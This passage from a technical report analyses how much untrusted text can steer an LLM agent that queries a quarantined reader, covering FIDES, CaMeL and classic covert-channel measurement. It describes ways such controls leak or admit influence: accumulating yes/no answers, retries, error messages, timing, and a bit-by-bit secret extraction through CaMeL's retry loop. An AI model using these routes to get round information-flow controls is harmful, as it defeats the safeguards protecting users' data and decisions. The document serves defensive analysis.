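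Costa and colleagues add a data type to the label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A boolean (a yes/no value) ranks below an enumeration (a choice from a fixed list), which ranks below a string of free text. If the reader extracts a yes/no answer from a stranger's email, their system, FIDES, labels the answer as an untrusted boolean. A security policy can then permit an action that relies on an untrusted boolean but refuse the same action if it relies on an untrusted string.

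In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The agent asks the reader whether there is a request and sees only its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is "yes", the reader extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the agent passes the variable to the calendar tool without opening it. Only one bit from the emails reaches the agent's context.

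The rule works as intended for one answer, but the label doesn't record how many answers the agent has looked at. Joining a label with itself gives the same label in any lattice, and FIDES joins the security part and the type part separately, so "untrusted boolean" joined with "untrusted boolean" is still "untrusted boolean". The system and user messages don't change this, because they start with the lowest label by default. The conversation therefore has the same label after twenty yes/no answers as after one, although the attacker may have chosen among about a million transcripts instead of two. A policy that accepts the label on the grounds that untrusted influence is "limited to 1 bit" would accept both conversations. This conclusion is an inference from the definition of the lattice, and FIDES's published tests neither confirm nor refute it.

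Mixed types have the same problem. A boolean joined with a three-way enumeration gets the enumeration's type, which can carry 1.58 bits, but the two answers together can carry 2.58 bits.

Labels normally track whether a stranger could have influenced some data at all, and taking the join works for that because a second influence doesn't change the answer. Capacity, however, adds up with each new answer, so the join undercounts it. Replacing the type with a number of bits and adding the numbers would overcount, because an agent that copied one answer and later combined the two copies would count it twice. A running total, updated each time the agent looks at a new answer, avoids both errors. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend their planning loop to record the session's actions and check policies against the whole record, which could also hold the total.

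Costa and colleagues didn't test the boolean option. They ran FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workplaces, but left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it. The policy checks stopped every attack that would have violated the policies, but this result doesn't cover an agent that may act on untrusted booleans. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, also describe the option as an escape hatch that FIDES's "own evaluation leaves closed". The option would matter most for tasks in which the agent's next step depends on the data. Costa and colleagues put only 5% of the workspace tasks in that group, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

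Garby and colleagues describe a similar accumulation of single bits in CaMeL, an agent design in which the privileged model writes a program and an interpreter tracks where the program's data came from. In their example, secrets leak out instead of an attacker's influence getting in. A single run can reveal one bit about a secret through whether the security policy blocked the run. They consider this unremarkable because most tracking systems tolerate a leak of about that size. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the tracking doesn't cover, so an adaptive program can repeat the test until it has extracted the whole secret one bit at a time. The tracking misses the total leak because it checks each run separately.

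One programming language for agents requires an explicit instruction, called an endorsement, wherever a program treats untrusted data as trusted. A reviewer can therefore find every endorsement in the code, but would still have to check how often each one can run, because a single endorsement inside a loop can admit any number of answers.

### Attackers who ask the questions

Much of the theory of repeated queries concerns the opposite case, where the attacker asks the questions and tries to learn a secret from the answers. Köpf and Basin's side-channel attacker chooses an input, observes the device's response, rules out the keys that don't fit, and chooses the next input based on the keys that remain. Their model measures how much uncertainty about the key is left after n steps of the best possible attack.

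In Köpf and Basin's model, the attacker's uncertainty about a key can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't learn more than 128 bits about a 128-bit key, however many queries the device answers. Influence over an agent has no such natural limit. The attacker can write any text in a bug report, and each new question gives that text another chance to affect the agent, so the influence can keep rising for as long as the agent keeps asking.

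The device in their model also answers according to a fixed function of the key and the input, so a long series of answers often reveals little. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a lecture on this model, gives the example of a password checker. If the attacker tries up to twenty different passwords and stops after a success, there are only 21 possible transcripts, because the success comes at one of the twenty guesses or not at all. The yes/no answers therefore reveal at most 4.39 bits. A controlled reader doesn't have to follow any such function, so its twenty answers can carry all 20 bits.

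A ceiling on attacker influence is also easier to calculate than the best attack on a key. Finding the best attack requires searching through the possible strategies, and the computation Bultan gives for an exact search becomes enormous after a handful of steps. A developer can calculate the ceiling from limits on the number of questions and the size of the answer sets, because no attack can produce more transcripts than the tree has leaves.

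Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested how the number of queries an attack needs relates to the information in each reply. They ran three kinds of attack on seven language models: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, obtaining harmful output despite a model's safety measures, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. For each setting, they estimated how many bits a reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed and counted the queries needed.

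For adaptive attacks, which revise each query based on earlier replies, the number of queries needed was roughly inversely proportional to the bits of information per reply. On a log-log plot, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that only paraphrased a prepared instruction had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, because they didn't use what the replies revealed. An attacker who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Showing the model's probabilities for each word as well cut this to about a hundred, and showing its written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

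Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a proof that the number of queries needed to reduce the chance of failure to ε is at least log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per query. This bound can't be right in every case. If each reply revealed a yes/no fact without error, it would carry one bit and a single query would be enough to learn the fact, but the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven queries for a 1% failure rate. The formula is more plausible when each reply gives only a faint, noisy hint, as in their experiments. The measured slopes don't depend on the proof, but the formula shouldn't be used for answers from a closed list, which may contain no noise.

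Their bits also measure only how much a model's reply reveals about whether an attack will work, which is narrower than attacker influence. A reply of hundreds of words may reveal only a small fraction of a bit about this. The ceiling for a quarantined reader counts everything an answer could convey, whether or not it helps the attacker, and assumes that the attacker chooses the answer freely. The attacker also can't gain influence faster by asking better questions, because the privileged agent writes them.

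The number of answers an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the number of bits each answer can carry. Gaining 20 bits of influence takes at least 20 yes/no answers, 9 five-way answers or 4 choices from a list of 52. Replacing five-way questions with yes/no questions makes the attacker wait a little over twice as long, if the agent keeps asking.

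## How operating-system security measures covert channels

The counts so far leave out side paths such as delays and error messages. Designers of secure operating systems have dealt with paths like these since the 1970s. They worked out how to find them, estimate how many bits per second each can carry, and decide which are slow enough to tolerate.

### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem. The aim is to ensure that a program written by someone else can't pass on the private data it is given. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, it can leak data by varying how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can detect. Lampson called such a path a covert channel.

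Confinement matters most in multilevel-secure systems, which keep data of several classifications on one computer. Every program runs at a level, such as Secret or Unclassified, and the operating system lets information flow to higher levels but not lower ones. Users can't waive this rule, even for their own files. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, points out that covert channels are worth analysing only under a compulsory rule like this. If users can share files freely, a malicious program running on a user's behalf can copy a secret directly into a public file.

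*Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for the developers of the Multics operating system, describes the attack that designers had in mind. A programmer with a low clearance writes a useful program and hides extra code in it, which makes it a Trojan horse. When a user with a high clearance runs the program, it does its job but also reads classified files. It can't write to any file that the programmer may read, so it changes something else about the computer that a second program, running at the programmer's low level, can observe.

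Covert channels can also damage integrity. In Gligor's example, a trusted user runs an accounts program that prints cheques and contains a Trojan horse. An untrusted user signals to the Trojan horse through a covert channel and so decides which cheques the program prints. This is the closer parallel to a quarantined reader because untrusted input steers a trusted program, although a privileged agent has no hidden code that responds to a signal.

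### Storage and timing channels

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's former standard for evaluating secure computers, contains *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which divides these channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the computer's resources so that another sees a change in response time.

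Loepere's standard storage channel uses a nearly full disk. The high-level program sends a 1 by taking the last free record on the disk, or a 0 by leaving it free. The low-level program then asks for a record and learns the bit from whether the request succeeds. The system checks who may read each file, but the amount of free space is not a file and has no classification.

Loepere's example of a timing channel uses paging. When a program needs data that are not in main memory, the system has to fetch a block of them, called a page, from disk. This event is called a page fault. The high-level program causes many page faults to send a 1 and few to send a 0. The low-level program causes one page fault and measures how long the system takes to handle it. Every other program on the machine causes page faults too, so the channel is very noisy. He still thinks that a sender who waited for a quiet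 period and encoded the message carefully could get a low but usable rate.

Gligor sees no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels. In practice, only the receiver in a timing channel needs a clock or another time reference.

### Finding the channels

The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, published Gligor's guide for companies that built secure systems and for the officials who evaluated them. The guide covers how to find covert channels, estimate the fastest rate at which each could carry information, and then remove, slow or audit them.

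A covert channel needs a shared resource that the sender can alter and the receiver can observe. Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from 1983, is a systematic way to look for such resources. Its rows are operations that programs can request, such as creating a file, and its columns are attributes of shared resources, such as the amount of free disk space. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reveals the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. Creating a file gets both letters in the column for free space, because it uses up space and fails when there is none.

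The analyst then adds indirect readings. If an operation reveals an attribute that the system sets according to a second attribute, the operation reveals the second as well. Any column that contains both an R and an M marks a possible channel. The analyst can dismiss a possible channel if the system already allows the two programs to communicate, if nothing useful could pass, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. For each remaining one, the analyst has to construct a realistic scenario in which a sender and receiver use it.

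Automatic tools that trace information through a specification raise many false alarms. In one analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP system, 68 possible violations remained after the proofs, and only 14 of them led to covert channels. Missed channels are a more serious problem. Gligor compares a matrix for three variables of a Unix system, which analysts built from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The analysts had missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. But analysing source code by hand is slow, and one such study took two programmer-years.

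The search for covert channels in Multics relied partly on brainstorming. Loepere describes putting several people who knew the system well in a room, where each proposed ways to misuse its mechanisms and the others criticized the ideas. The group then researched the ideas on the resulting list. Any estimate of a system's total leakage leaves out channels that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating how fast a channel can run

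Gligor uses "bandwidth" for the number of bits per second a covert channel can carry, and concedes that this misuses a communications engineering term for a range of frequencies. The estimate assumes that only the sender and receiver are running, that there is no noise, and that coordination between the two takes no time. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but a designer can't rely on them to be running. The ceiling on a reader's answer is based on the same kind of worst-case assumption.

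For a quick estimate, the guide gives the formula

B(0) = b × (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)⁻¹.

One example is a covert channel in Secure Xenix, a Unix system with added protection, running on an IBM PS/2 computer. Unix keeps inodes, the records that describe files, in a table of limited size. The sender fills the table to send a 1 and leaves an entry free to send a 0. The receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file, which fails if the table is full.

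| Symbol | Meaning | Inode-table channel |
|---|---|---|
| B(0) | Maximum rate when no other program delays the sender or receiver | 47.28 bits per second |
| b | Encoding factor, which is 1 in most practical cases | 1 |
| Tr | Average time the receiver takes to read a signal and reset the resource | 12.1 milliseconds |
| Ts | Average time the sender takes to set the resource | 3.05 milliseconds |
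| Tcs | Time of one context switch, when the processor stops running one program and starts another | 3 milliseconds |

The formula counts the context switch twice because control passes from the sender to the receiver and back for every bit. The sender's and receiver's times are averages over four cases, since their work depends on the current bit and the previous one. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, whether it succeeds or fails, and closing one takes 0.2. The receiver always tries to open a file and closes it in the two cases where it succeeds, so its average is 12.1 milliseconds. The sender does nothing when the bit is unchanged and otherwise closes or opens a file, so its average is (0 + 0.2 + 0 + 12) ÷ 4 = 3.05 milliseconds. With the two context switches, the whole cycle takes 21.15 milliseconds, and 1,000 ÷ 21.15 is about 47.28 bits per second.

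The formula assumes that the sender transmits as many 0s as 1s. A sender can go faster by using the quicker signal more often, so the formula can underestimate the maximum rate. Finding the true maximum requires counting the possible messages, which is easiest to show with a timing channel.

### A timing channel with two reply times

Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, consider a processor that takes jobs in turn from a high-level queue and a low-level queue. If the high-level program has submitted nothing, a low-level job finishes after one unit of time. If it has submitted a job, the low-level program waits two units. If the unit is one second and no other program interferes, the high-level program can choose whether the low-level program waits one second or two for each reply.

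If it uses the two equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.667 bits per second. To find the maximum, let N(t) be the number of different sequences of replies that take exactly t seconds. Each sequence starts either with a one-second reply, leaving t − 1 seconds to fill, or with a two-second reply, leaving t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The number of possible sequences lasting exactly one second, two seconds, three seconds and so on follows the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In ten seconds the sender can choose among 89 sequences, which is 6.48 bits. In a minute it can choose among about 2.5 trillion, which is 41.2 bits, or 0.686 bits per second.

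Capacity is the rate that this figure approaches as the time grows. If the capacity is C bits per second, N(t) eventually grows in proportion to 2^(Ct). Putting this into the equation for N(t) and dividing both sides by 2^(Ct) gives

2^(−C) + 2^(−2C) = 1.

If y = 2^(−C), this becomes y + y² = 1, whose positive solution is y = (√5 − 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.618. So C = log₂(1 ÷ 0.618) = log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per second.

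The sender reaches this rate by making about 62% of the replies short. Each reply then carries 0.959 bits instead of 1, but the average reply takes 1.38 seconds instead of 1.5, so the sender transmits more bits per second.

The same equation, with a term for each possible reply time, gives the capacity for other sets of reply times. Allowing a three-second reply as well raises the capacity to 0.88 bits per second, and allowing replies of any whole number of seconds raises it to exactly 1. Bringing the two reply times closer together also raises the capacity. It is about 0.95 with replies of 1 and 1.1 seconds, because the long reply takes only 0.1 seconds more than the short one. Reducing the variation in a system's response times therefore helps only if the remaining differences are too small for the receiver to measure.

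If other high-level programs also submit jobs, some replies the sender meant to be short will come out long. Moskowitz and colleagues show that the capacity of this noisy channel is still the logarithm of the solution to a single equation, which now includes the error rate.

Applying the exact count to the inode table needs two equations, because the time to send a bit depends on whether the table is already full. Let F(t) and G(t) be the numbers of messages lasting t milliseconds that start with the table full and not full. The guide's timings give

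F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = F(t − 30) + G(t − 18.2).

The solution is 47.63 bits per second, slightly more than the 47.28 given by the quick formula. Gligor reports that the two methods differ by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 take similar times to send.

The quick formula and the exact method can differ more when the two transmission times are far apart. In another Secure Xenix channel, the low-level program tries to delete a directory, and the deletion fails if the high-level program has put a file in it. Sending a 0 takes just under half a second and sending a 1 takes about three seconds. The quick formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide gives 0.512 for the exact method, but this must be a mistake, because its own equation gives 0.744, 30% above the quick estimate.

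### Capacity and state machines

These calculations assume that one sender and one receiver have the computer to themselves. An operating system normally has many users, and their commands arrive in no fixed order. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity* shows how to apply Shannon's theory to such a system.

Millen treats the operating system as a state machine, with one rule that gives the next state for each command and another that gives what each user sees in each state. To measure the flow from user X to user Y, he treats the period between one output to Y and the next as a single use of a channel. The input is the whole sequence of commands that X enters in that period, and the output is what Y sees at the end. Commands from everyone else act as noise.

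Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had already proposed a yes-or-no test for such machines. User X is non-interfering with user Y if deleting all of X's commands from any sequence of commands leaves Y's output unchanged. Millen proves that if X passes this test, no information, in Shannon's sense, flows from X to Y, provided X's commands are independent of the other users'.

A channel can have zero capacity even when one user interferes with another, as he shows with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1, and three users, X, Y and Z. Any command from any user flips the state, which Y can see, so X interferes with Y. If Y knows how many commands the users other than X have entered, Y can tell from the state whether X entered an odd or even number, which is one bit. But if Y can't observe Z, and Z is equally likely to enter an odd or even number, Y learns nothing about X from the state and the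 capacity is zero. If the users other than X enter an odd number of commands 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.531 bits, the same as for the yes/no reader described earlier that errs 10% of the time.

Non-interference is therefore a pessimistic test, because it in effect assumes that the receiver knows or controls what all the other users do. A security bound needs this assumption, since Z may be working with the attacker.

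Millen's capacity is measured in bits per observation, so the rate in bits per second depends on how often Y looks. A one-bit channel that Y can observe once every ten seconds carries at most 0.1 bits per second. Looking more often raises the rate only up to a point, because X needs time to enter a command between observations.

### The Orange Book's rates

The Orange Book requires a search for covert storage channels in systems of class B2 and above, and for timing channels from class B3. Its guideline on acceptable channel speeds uses three rates. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows how long a channel at each rate would take to leak a 64-bit encryption key.

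| Rate in bits per second | Guideline | Reason | Time to leak 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A faster channel is "high", and a system with classified data should not contain one | Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed | 0.64 seconds |
| 1 | A slower channel is acceptable in most settings | Slowing channels that are deeply built into a design can cost a great deal | 64 seconds |
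| 0.1 | Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of a faster channel | Administrators can then detect serious leaks and act on them | 10 minutes 40 seconds |

Loepere's bands for Multics are similar but more lenient for slow channels. The developers could ignore channels below 1 bit per second and only had to describe those of 1 to 10 bits per second in the security administrator's manual. They had to at least audit channels of 10 to 100 bits per second, and remove or slow down any above 100.

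None of these figures comes from an analysis of the harm a leak would do. Gligor says this about the limits of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and argues that the right limit depends on the data. One of his examples is a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of farm crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, would leak fewer than 20 images an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. An administrator would probably notice a leak that ran for hours. In his other example, the system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

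### Removing, slowing and auditing

The surest way to remove a channel is to stop sharing the resource. If every program has its own fixed allowance of disk space, none can tell how much the others have used, but some of the space goes unused. Closing a channel can also break existing software. The directory channel would close if the system deleted directories that still contain files, but many Unix programs depend on such deletions failing. As long as programs share processors, memory and the connections between them, some timing channels will remain.

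Designers can slow a covert channel by adding noise or delay. Many systems number new processes (running programs) in order, so a receiver can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, another program started one in between. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random reduces that to almost nothing with negligible overhead. To weaken timing channels, one system randomised the relation between real time and the time that programs could see, which slowed a VAX computer by 5–6%. Delays work best on error messages, such as the failure to open a file when a table is full, because ordinary programs rarely trigger them. Loepere also suggests making replies less precise, which is equivalent to shortening an answer set. For example, a system could report a leaf's colour as "orange" without distinguishing "burnt amber"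 from "rust".

Noise can hamper legitimate users much more when it affects the work itself. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a database that keeps copies of low-level records at higher levels. An update to a low-level record succeeds only if every user who holds a copy votes to accept it, and the low-level user learns only the overall result. A Trojan horse can send a 1 by voting to reject the update and a 0 by voting to accept it. To limit this leak, the system can make users reject updates at random. With 13 other users who each reject 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But even when no Trojan horse is present, an honest low-level user then needs nearly five attempts on average to get an update accepted.

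Moskowitz and Kang conclude that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems, because reliable software needs acknowledgements and an acknowledgement can carry a signal. Their device, the pump, reduces the leak by storing messages from the low level in a buffer and acknowledging each one after a random delay based on how quickly the high level has been responding. The low-level user still learns that the message arrived, but the timing of the acknowledgement reveals little.

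Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use. It suits the disk channel, since a program that repeatedly asks for space on a full disk looks suspicious, but it is useless for the paging channel, because page faults happen all the time. Gligor adds that an auditor usually can't tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first.

### The small message criterion

Because capacity is a long-run rate, it can be zero for a channel that is still dangerous. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel whose first use takes 1 tick of the clock, its second 2 ticks, its third 4 ticks, and so on, doubling each time. Each use sends one bit. After n uses the receiver has n bits and 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the capacity is the limit of

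n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1),

which is zero. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message in 15 ticks without any errors. They also mention a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise from then on. Its capacity is zero as well, although 100 bits are more than enough for the 64-bit key in Gligor's example.

Gligor calls a channel transient if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then stops working. He considers such channels a threat only if the amount is large. This seems too lenient, since his own example shows how much harm 64 bits can do.

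To cover these cases, Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion, which tests whether a channel can pass a short but damaging message, whatever the channel's capacity. The criterion defines what a system will tolerate by the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. For the eight-hour keys, an administrator might rule that no channel may deliver 64 bits in under eight hours with 90% of them correct. A steady channel of 0.1 bits per second fails this test, although the Orange Book would accept it. A channel that sends 64 bits in its first minute and then only noise also fails.

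The fidelity threshold has to account for what an attacker can do with a damaged message. If a stolen 64-bit key arrives with up to four wrong bits in unknown places, only 679,121 keys are possible, and a computer can try them all quickly.

Moskowitz and Kang intend the criterion to supplement capacity, which remains the better measure for long files. They don't propose values for the three quantities or a way to choose them, and they expect a system's owners to tighten the limits as the data become more sensitive. The length is the hardest to choose because it depends on the shortest message that could do serious harm. For an agent that acts on yes/no answers, that message may be a single bit.

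## Estimating the bandwidth of a question-and-answer session

The steps for finding and measuring covert channels apply to agents with little change. For example, a coding agent might question a quarantined reader about each new issue in a public repository. Estimating the bandwidth then requires listing everything about the issue that can reach the agent or the software around it, and counting the values each item can take.

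The National Computer Security Center's guide defines communication as covert only if the security policy forbids it, so which channels count as covert depends on the policy. Suppose the policy lets the reader pass the agent one value from the answer set for each question, and nothing else. The answer is then an authorised channel, and anything else that the attacker can vary and the agent can notice is covert. If the developer adds "can't tell" to every answer set, the reader's failure to find an answer becomes authorised too, so the developer now counts that information, although the amount that flows is the same.

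*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that a program's timing or termination can depend on untrusted data as well as on secrets. Such signals can therefore carry an attacker's influence as well as leak secrets.

### Signals outside the answer set

In the table, n is the size of the answer set. The last column assumes, as before, that the attacker controls the signal completely.

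| Signal | Closest type | Who can observe it | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answer | Authorised | Agent | log₂ n bits per question |
| Refusal by the reader | Storage | Agent, if the controller reports it | One more value per question |
| "Not enough information" flag | Storage | Agent | One more value, or no limit if the reader may explain in free text |
| Reply that breaks the schema | Storage | Controller, and the agent if told | One more value, or no limit if the error message quotes the reply |
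| Timeout or other error | Storage, triggered by time | Controller, and the agent if told | One more value per question |
| Number of retries | Storage if the agent sees failed attempts, otherwise timing | Controller, and sometimes the agent | log₂(r + 1) bits for up to r retries |
| Reply time | Timing | Controller, and the agent if the software records it | log₂ of the number of distinguishable times |
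| Order of m parallel replies | Timing | Agent, if replies appear as they arrive | log₂(m!) bits |
| Length of the reply or the issue | Storage | Controller, and the agent if it sees sizes | log₂ of the number of possible lengths |
| Number of untrusted items | Storage | Agent, in many designs | log₂(m + 1) bits for up to m items |
| Blocked tool call | Storage | Agent | One bit per call |

Error messages are the most dangerous entry, because they can reopen the free-text path that the answer set closed. When a parser rejects a reply, its error message often includes the part it couldn't read. If the controller passes that message to the privileged agent, the attacker can get text to the agent by making the reader include it in an invalid reply. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the function that queries the reader retries up to three times after a parse error, in a separate conversation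 that it then discards. If the last attempt also fails, the function returns the error text. This is safe in their language because the text keeps its untrusted label, so a tool can refuse it. A controller without labels should replace every such message with a fixed code.

A "not enough information" flag has the same weakness if the reader can explain in its own words what is missing. The explanation would help the agent, but it is free text from an untrusted model. A flag without an explanation adds only one possible answer. A developer who needs more detail can let the reader choose from a short list of reasons and count each one as a possible answer.

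The number of items is easy to overlook because it isn't part of any item's text. When a tool in FIDES returns a list of emails, the planner sees a separate variable in place of each untrusted subject line and body. The planner can still count the emails, and anyone who can send one can raise the count. For an issue with up to 30 comments, the count has 31 possible values and adds at most 4.95 bits. If the controller also reports the issue's length as any number up to 65,535 characters, that adds at most 16 bits, more than the answers to a dozen yes/no questions.

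One of Costa and colleagues' tests shows that an agent may act on this kind of surrounding data. The user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines but showed their amounts and dates, which the test labeled as trusted because no attack in the benchmark targeted them. The planner judged a large transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without opening any hidden field, which broke no policy. But in real life the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger who sent that payment could have triggered the password change by making it large.

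### Failures and retries within one question

An answer to a question with five listed options carries at most 2.32 bits. If the controller reports every failure with the same code, there are six possible outcomes, or 2.58 bits. If the agent can distinguish refusals, missing-information flags, schema failures and timeouts, there are nine, or 3.17 bits.

Retries make a larger difference. Suppose the controller allows two retries after any failure, and the agent sees what happened each time. The question can succeed on the first attempt (5 outcomes), on the second after one of four kinds of failure (4 × 5 = 20), or on the third after two failures (4 × 4 × 5 = 80). It can also fail three times (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). The total is 169 outcomes, or 7.40 bits, more than three times the maximum for the answer alone. With the same retries, even a yes/no question has 106 outcomes, or 6.73 bits.

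If the controller retries without telling the agent and reports only the final result, the five-way question again has nine possible outcomes, or six if there is a single failure code. The reader still gets three attempts, so an honest reader benefits just as much from the retries. The agent loses only the history of failures, which it rarely needs.

A check on the answer can also add an outcome. Garby and colleagues sketch a function that relabels a value as trusted only if it belongs to a fixed list of n values. They put the attacker's influence at no more than log₂ n bits, but leave a formal proof to future work. A value that isn't on the list passes through with its untrusted label, and a program in their language can test that label to detect that the value wasn't on the list. That makes n + 1 outcomes, which raises the ceiling for a yes/no value from 1 bit to 1.58.

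Blocked tool calls work the same way. In Costa and colleagues' formal model of FIDES, the agent's loop stops as soon as a call violates the policy. In the version they tested, the loop skips the call and reports the block to the planner, which can then try something else. Suppose a session makes ten calls and the attacker can decide whether the policy blocks each one. If the loop stops at the first block, there are 11 possible outcomes, or 3.46 bits. If it continues, there are 2¹⁰ outcomes, or 10 bits. An attacker will seldom have this much control, because most labels depend on the data's source rather than its content. But a rule about who may receive an email depends on the recipient's address, and the agent may have taken that address from the untrusted text.

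### What FIDES leaves outside its guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, any given sequence of steps the agent might follow has the same effect on public data whatever the secret data are. For instance, the agent can't copy a secret into a public message. The property doesn't cover implicit flows, in which information escapes because the secret affects which steps the agent follows. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn a little this way. The model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

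They accept these gaps because closing them would restrict the agent too much. Extending the guarantee to implicit flows would in practice mean forbidding the agent from calling any tool that writes public data after it has called one that might have read a secret. For example, an assistant that had opened a private calendar could no longer post to a public page, even if the post had nothing to do with the calendar.

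An answer from a quarantined reader influences the agent mainly through an implicit flow. The agent reads a value such as "documentation change" and chooses a different next step, rather than copying the value into a file. FIDES tracks this influence for integrity, because inspecting an answer gives the whole conversation the answer's label. But its labels can't track influence through data that they mark as trusted, such as the amounts in the bank example.

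### The retry loop around CaMeL

The leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL needs only one signal, whether a run succeeded. The agent's program is written so that the security policy blocks it if a chosen bit of a secret is 1 and lets it finish if the bit is 0. After a failure, the software around the interpreter asks for a new program, which can test the next bit.

Every run starts with clean labels, even though its program may depend on an error message from the previous run. CaMeL's designers acknowledged this and censored the error messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring gives no formal guarantee. It can reduce a failure to a single uninformative code, but the agent still learns that the run failed.

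The attack also needs a privileged model that writes such a program, and an attacker who controls only the untrusted text can't directly order one. The flaw therefore weakens the guarantee more than it provides a ready-made exploit. A developer who has worked out a ceiling for one session can easily make the same mistake by wrapping the session in a script that restarts it after a failure. If each new session receives notes about the previous failure, the attacker's influence carries over from one session to the next, and three attempts can carry three times as many bits as one. If a new session receives nothing, its decisions depend only on its own transcript, though any changes the failed session made to the repository remain.

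Garby and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the retries to a time when there is nothing to leak. Their agent, Randori, first practises on made-up data, where every tool's response is safe to trust and the tools that make changes do nothing. It can revise its program several times before writing a final version, which runs once on the real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 36 of 48 runs in a banking benchmark without attacks, so the agent can still do useful work. But rehearsal reveals only the mistakes that show up on made-up data. An agent that questions a reader could rehearse its questions and formats on sample issues, but it couldn't find out in advance that a real issue leaves out the version number.

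### Why guarantees allow one bit per run

Many tools that track information flow have a similar gap by design. They usually aim for the non-interference described earlier, applied to a program's secret inputs and public outputs. Most enforce a weaker version, called termination-insensitive non-interference, which compares only runs that finish. A program that loops forever if a secret bit is 1, and otherwise stops, passes. Designers accept this gap because the strict version would reject many harmless programs, such as any with a loop whose length depends on a secret.

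The usual defence is that this leaks at most one bit, which is true for a program that runs once and gives its output at the end. If the program finishes, its public output is the same whatever the secret, so an observer can see only that output or no output. Two possible observations carry at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) examines programs that produce output while they run. For example, a program could count upwards from zero, print a "0" at each step, and hang when the count reaches the secret number. Every character it prints is harmless, and a leak-checking tool that ignores termination accepts the program. But an observer who counts the zeros learns the whole secret. A 32-bit secret can leak this way in under six seconds.

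Each extra bit in the secret doubles the number of steps this attack takes, so at the same speed a 64-bit key could take about 800 years. If someone can restart the program, it leaks one bit per run, and the same key takes only 64 runs. The same difference between logarithmic and proportional growth appeared earlier in sessions with different stopping rules.

Garby and colleagues prove a numerical limit for programs whose behaviour is partly random, as an agent's is. If two runs differ only in data that the observer isn't supposed to learn about, the statistical distance between their visible results can't exceed the average of their chances of not finishing. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each result. If one run hangs 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 3%. An agent that almost always finishes therefore leaks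 very little through the runs that don't. The limit gives less protection if an attacker can make the agent hang at will, for instance with an issue that the reader can't process.

As calculated earlier, stopping a single question-and-answer session early adds less than one bit to what the answers already carry, but the possibility of a restart matters much more.

### A worked estimate

The following estimate is for an agent with these features, all of them invented:

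- It asks up to ten questions about each issue, each with up to five listed answers.
- It can tell apart four kinds of failure.
- The controller allows two retries per question.
- Fifty new issues arrive each day, and each one gets its own session.

The agent has access to different signals in each row of the table. The failure rows also allow for sessions in which some questions fail and the rest go ahead.

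| What the agent sees | Outcomes per question | Bits per session | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answers only | 5 | 23.2 | 1,161 |
| Answers and one failure code, with retries hidden | 6 | 25.8 | 1,292 |
| Answers and four kinds of failure, with retries hidden | 9 | 31.7 | 1,585 |
| Answers, four kinds of failure and every retry | 169 | 74.0 | 3,700 |
| Answers and reply times in whole seconds, from 1 to 60 | 300 | 82.3 | 4,114 |

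The fourth row describes the agent as specified. It allows at most 74 bits per session, and the listed answers account for less than a third of them. Showing the agent the issue's comment count, up to 30, would bring the total to about 79 bits. Hiding the retries and merging the failures removes 48 of the 74 bits, and the reader can still answer everything it could before.

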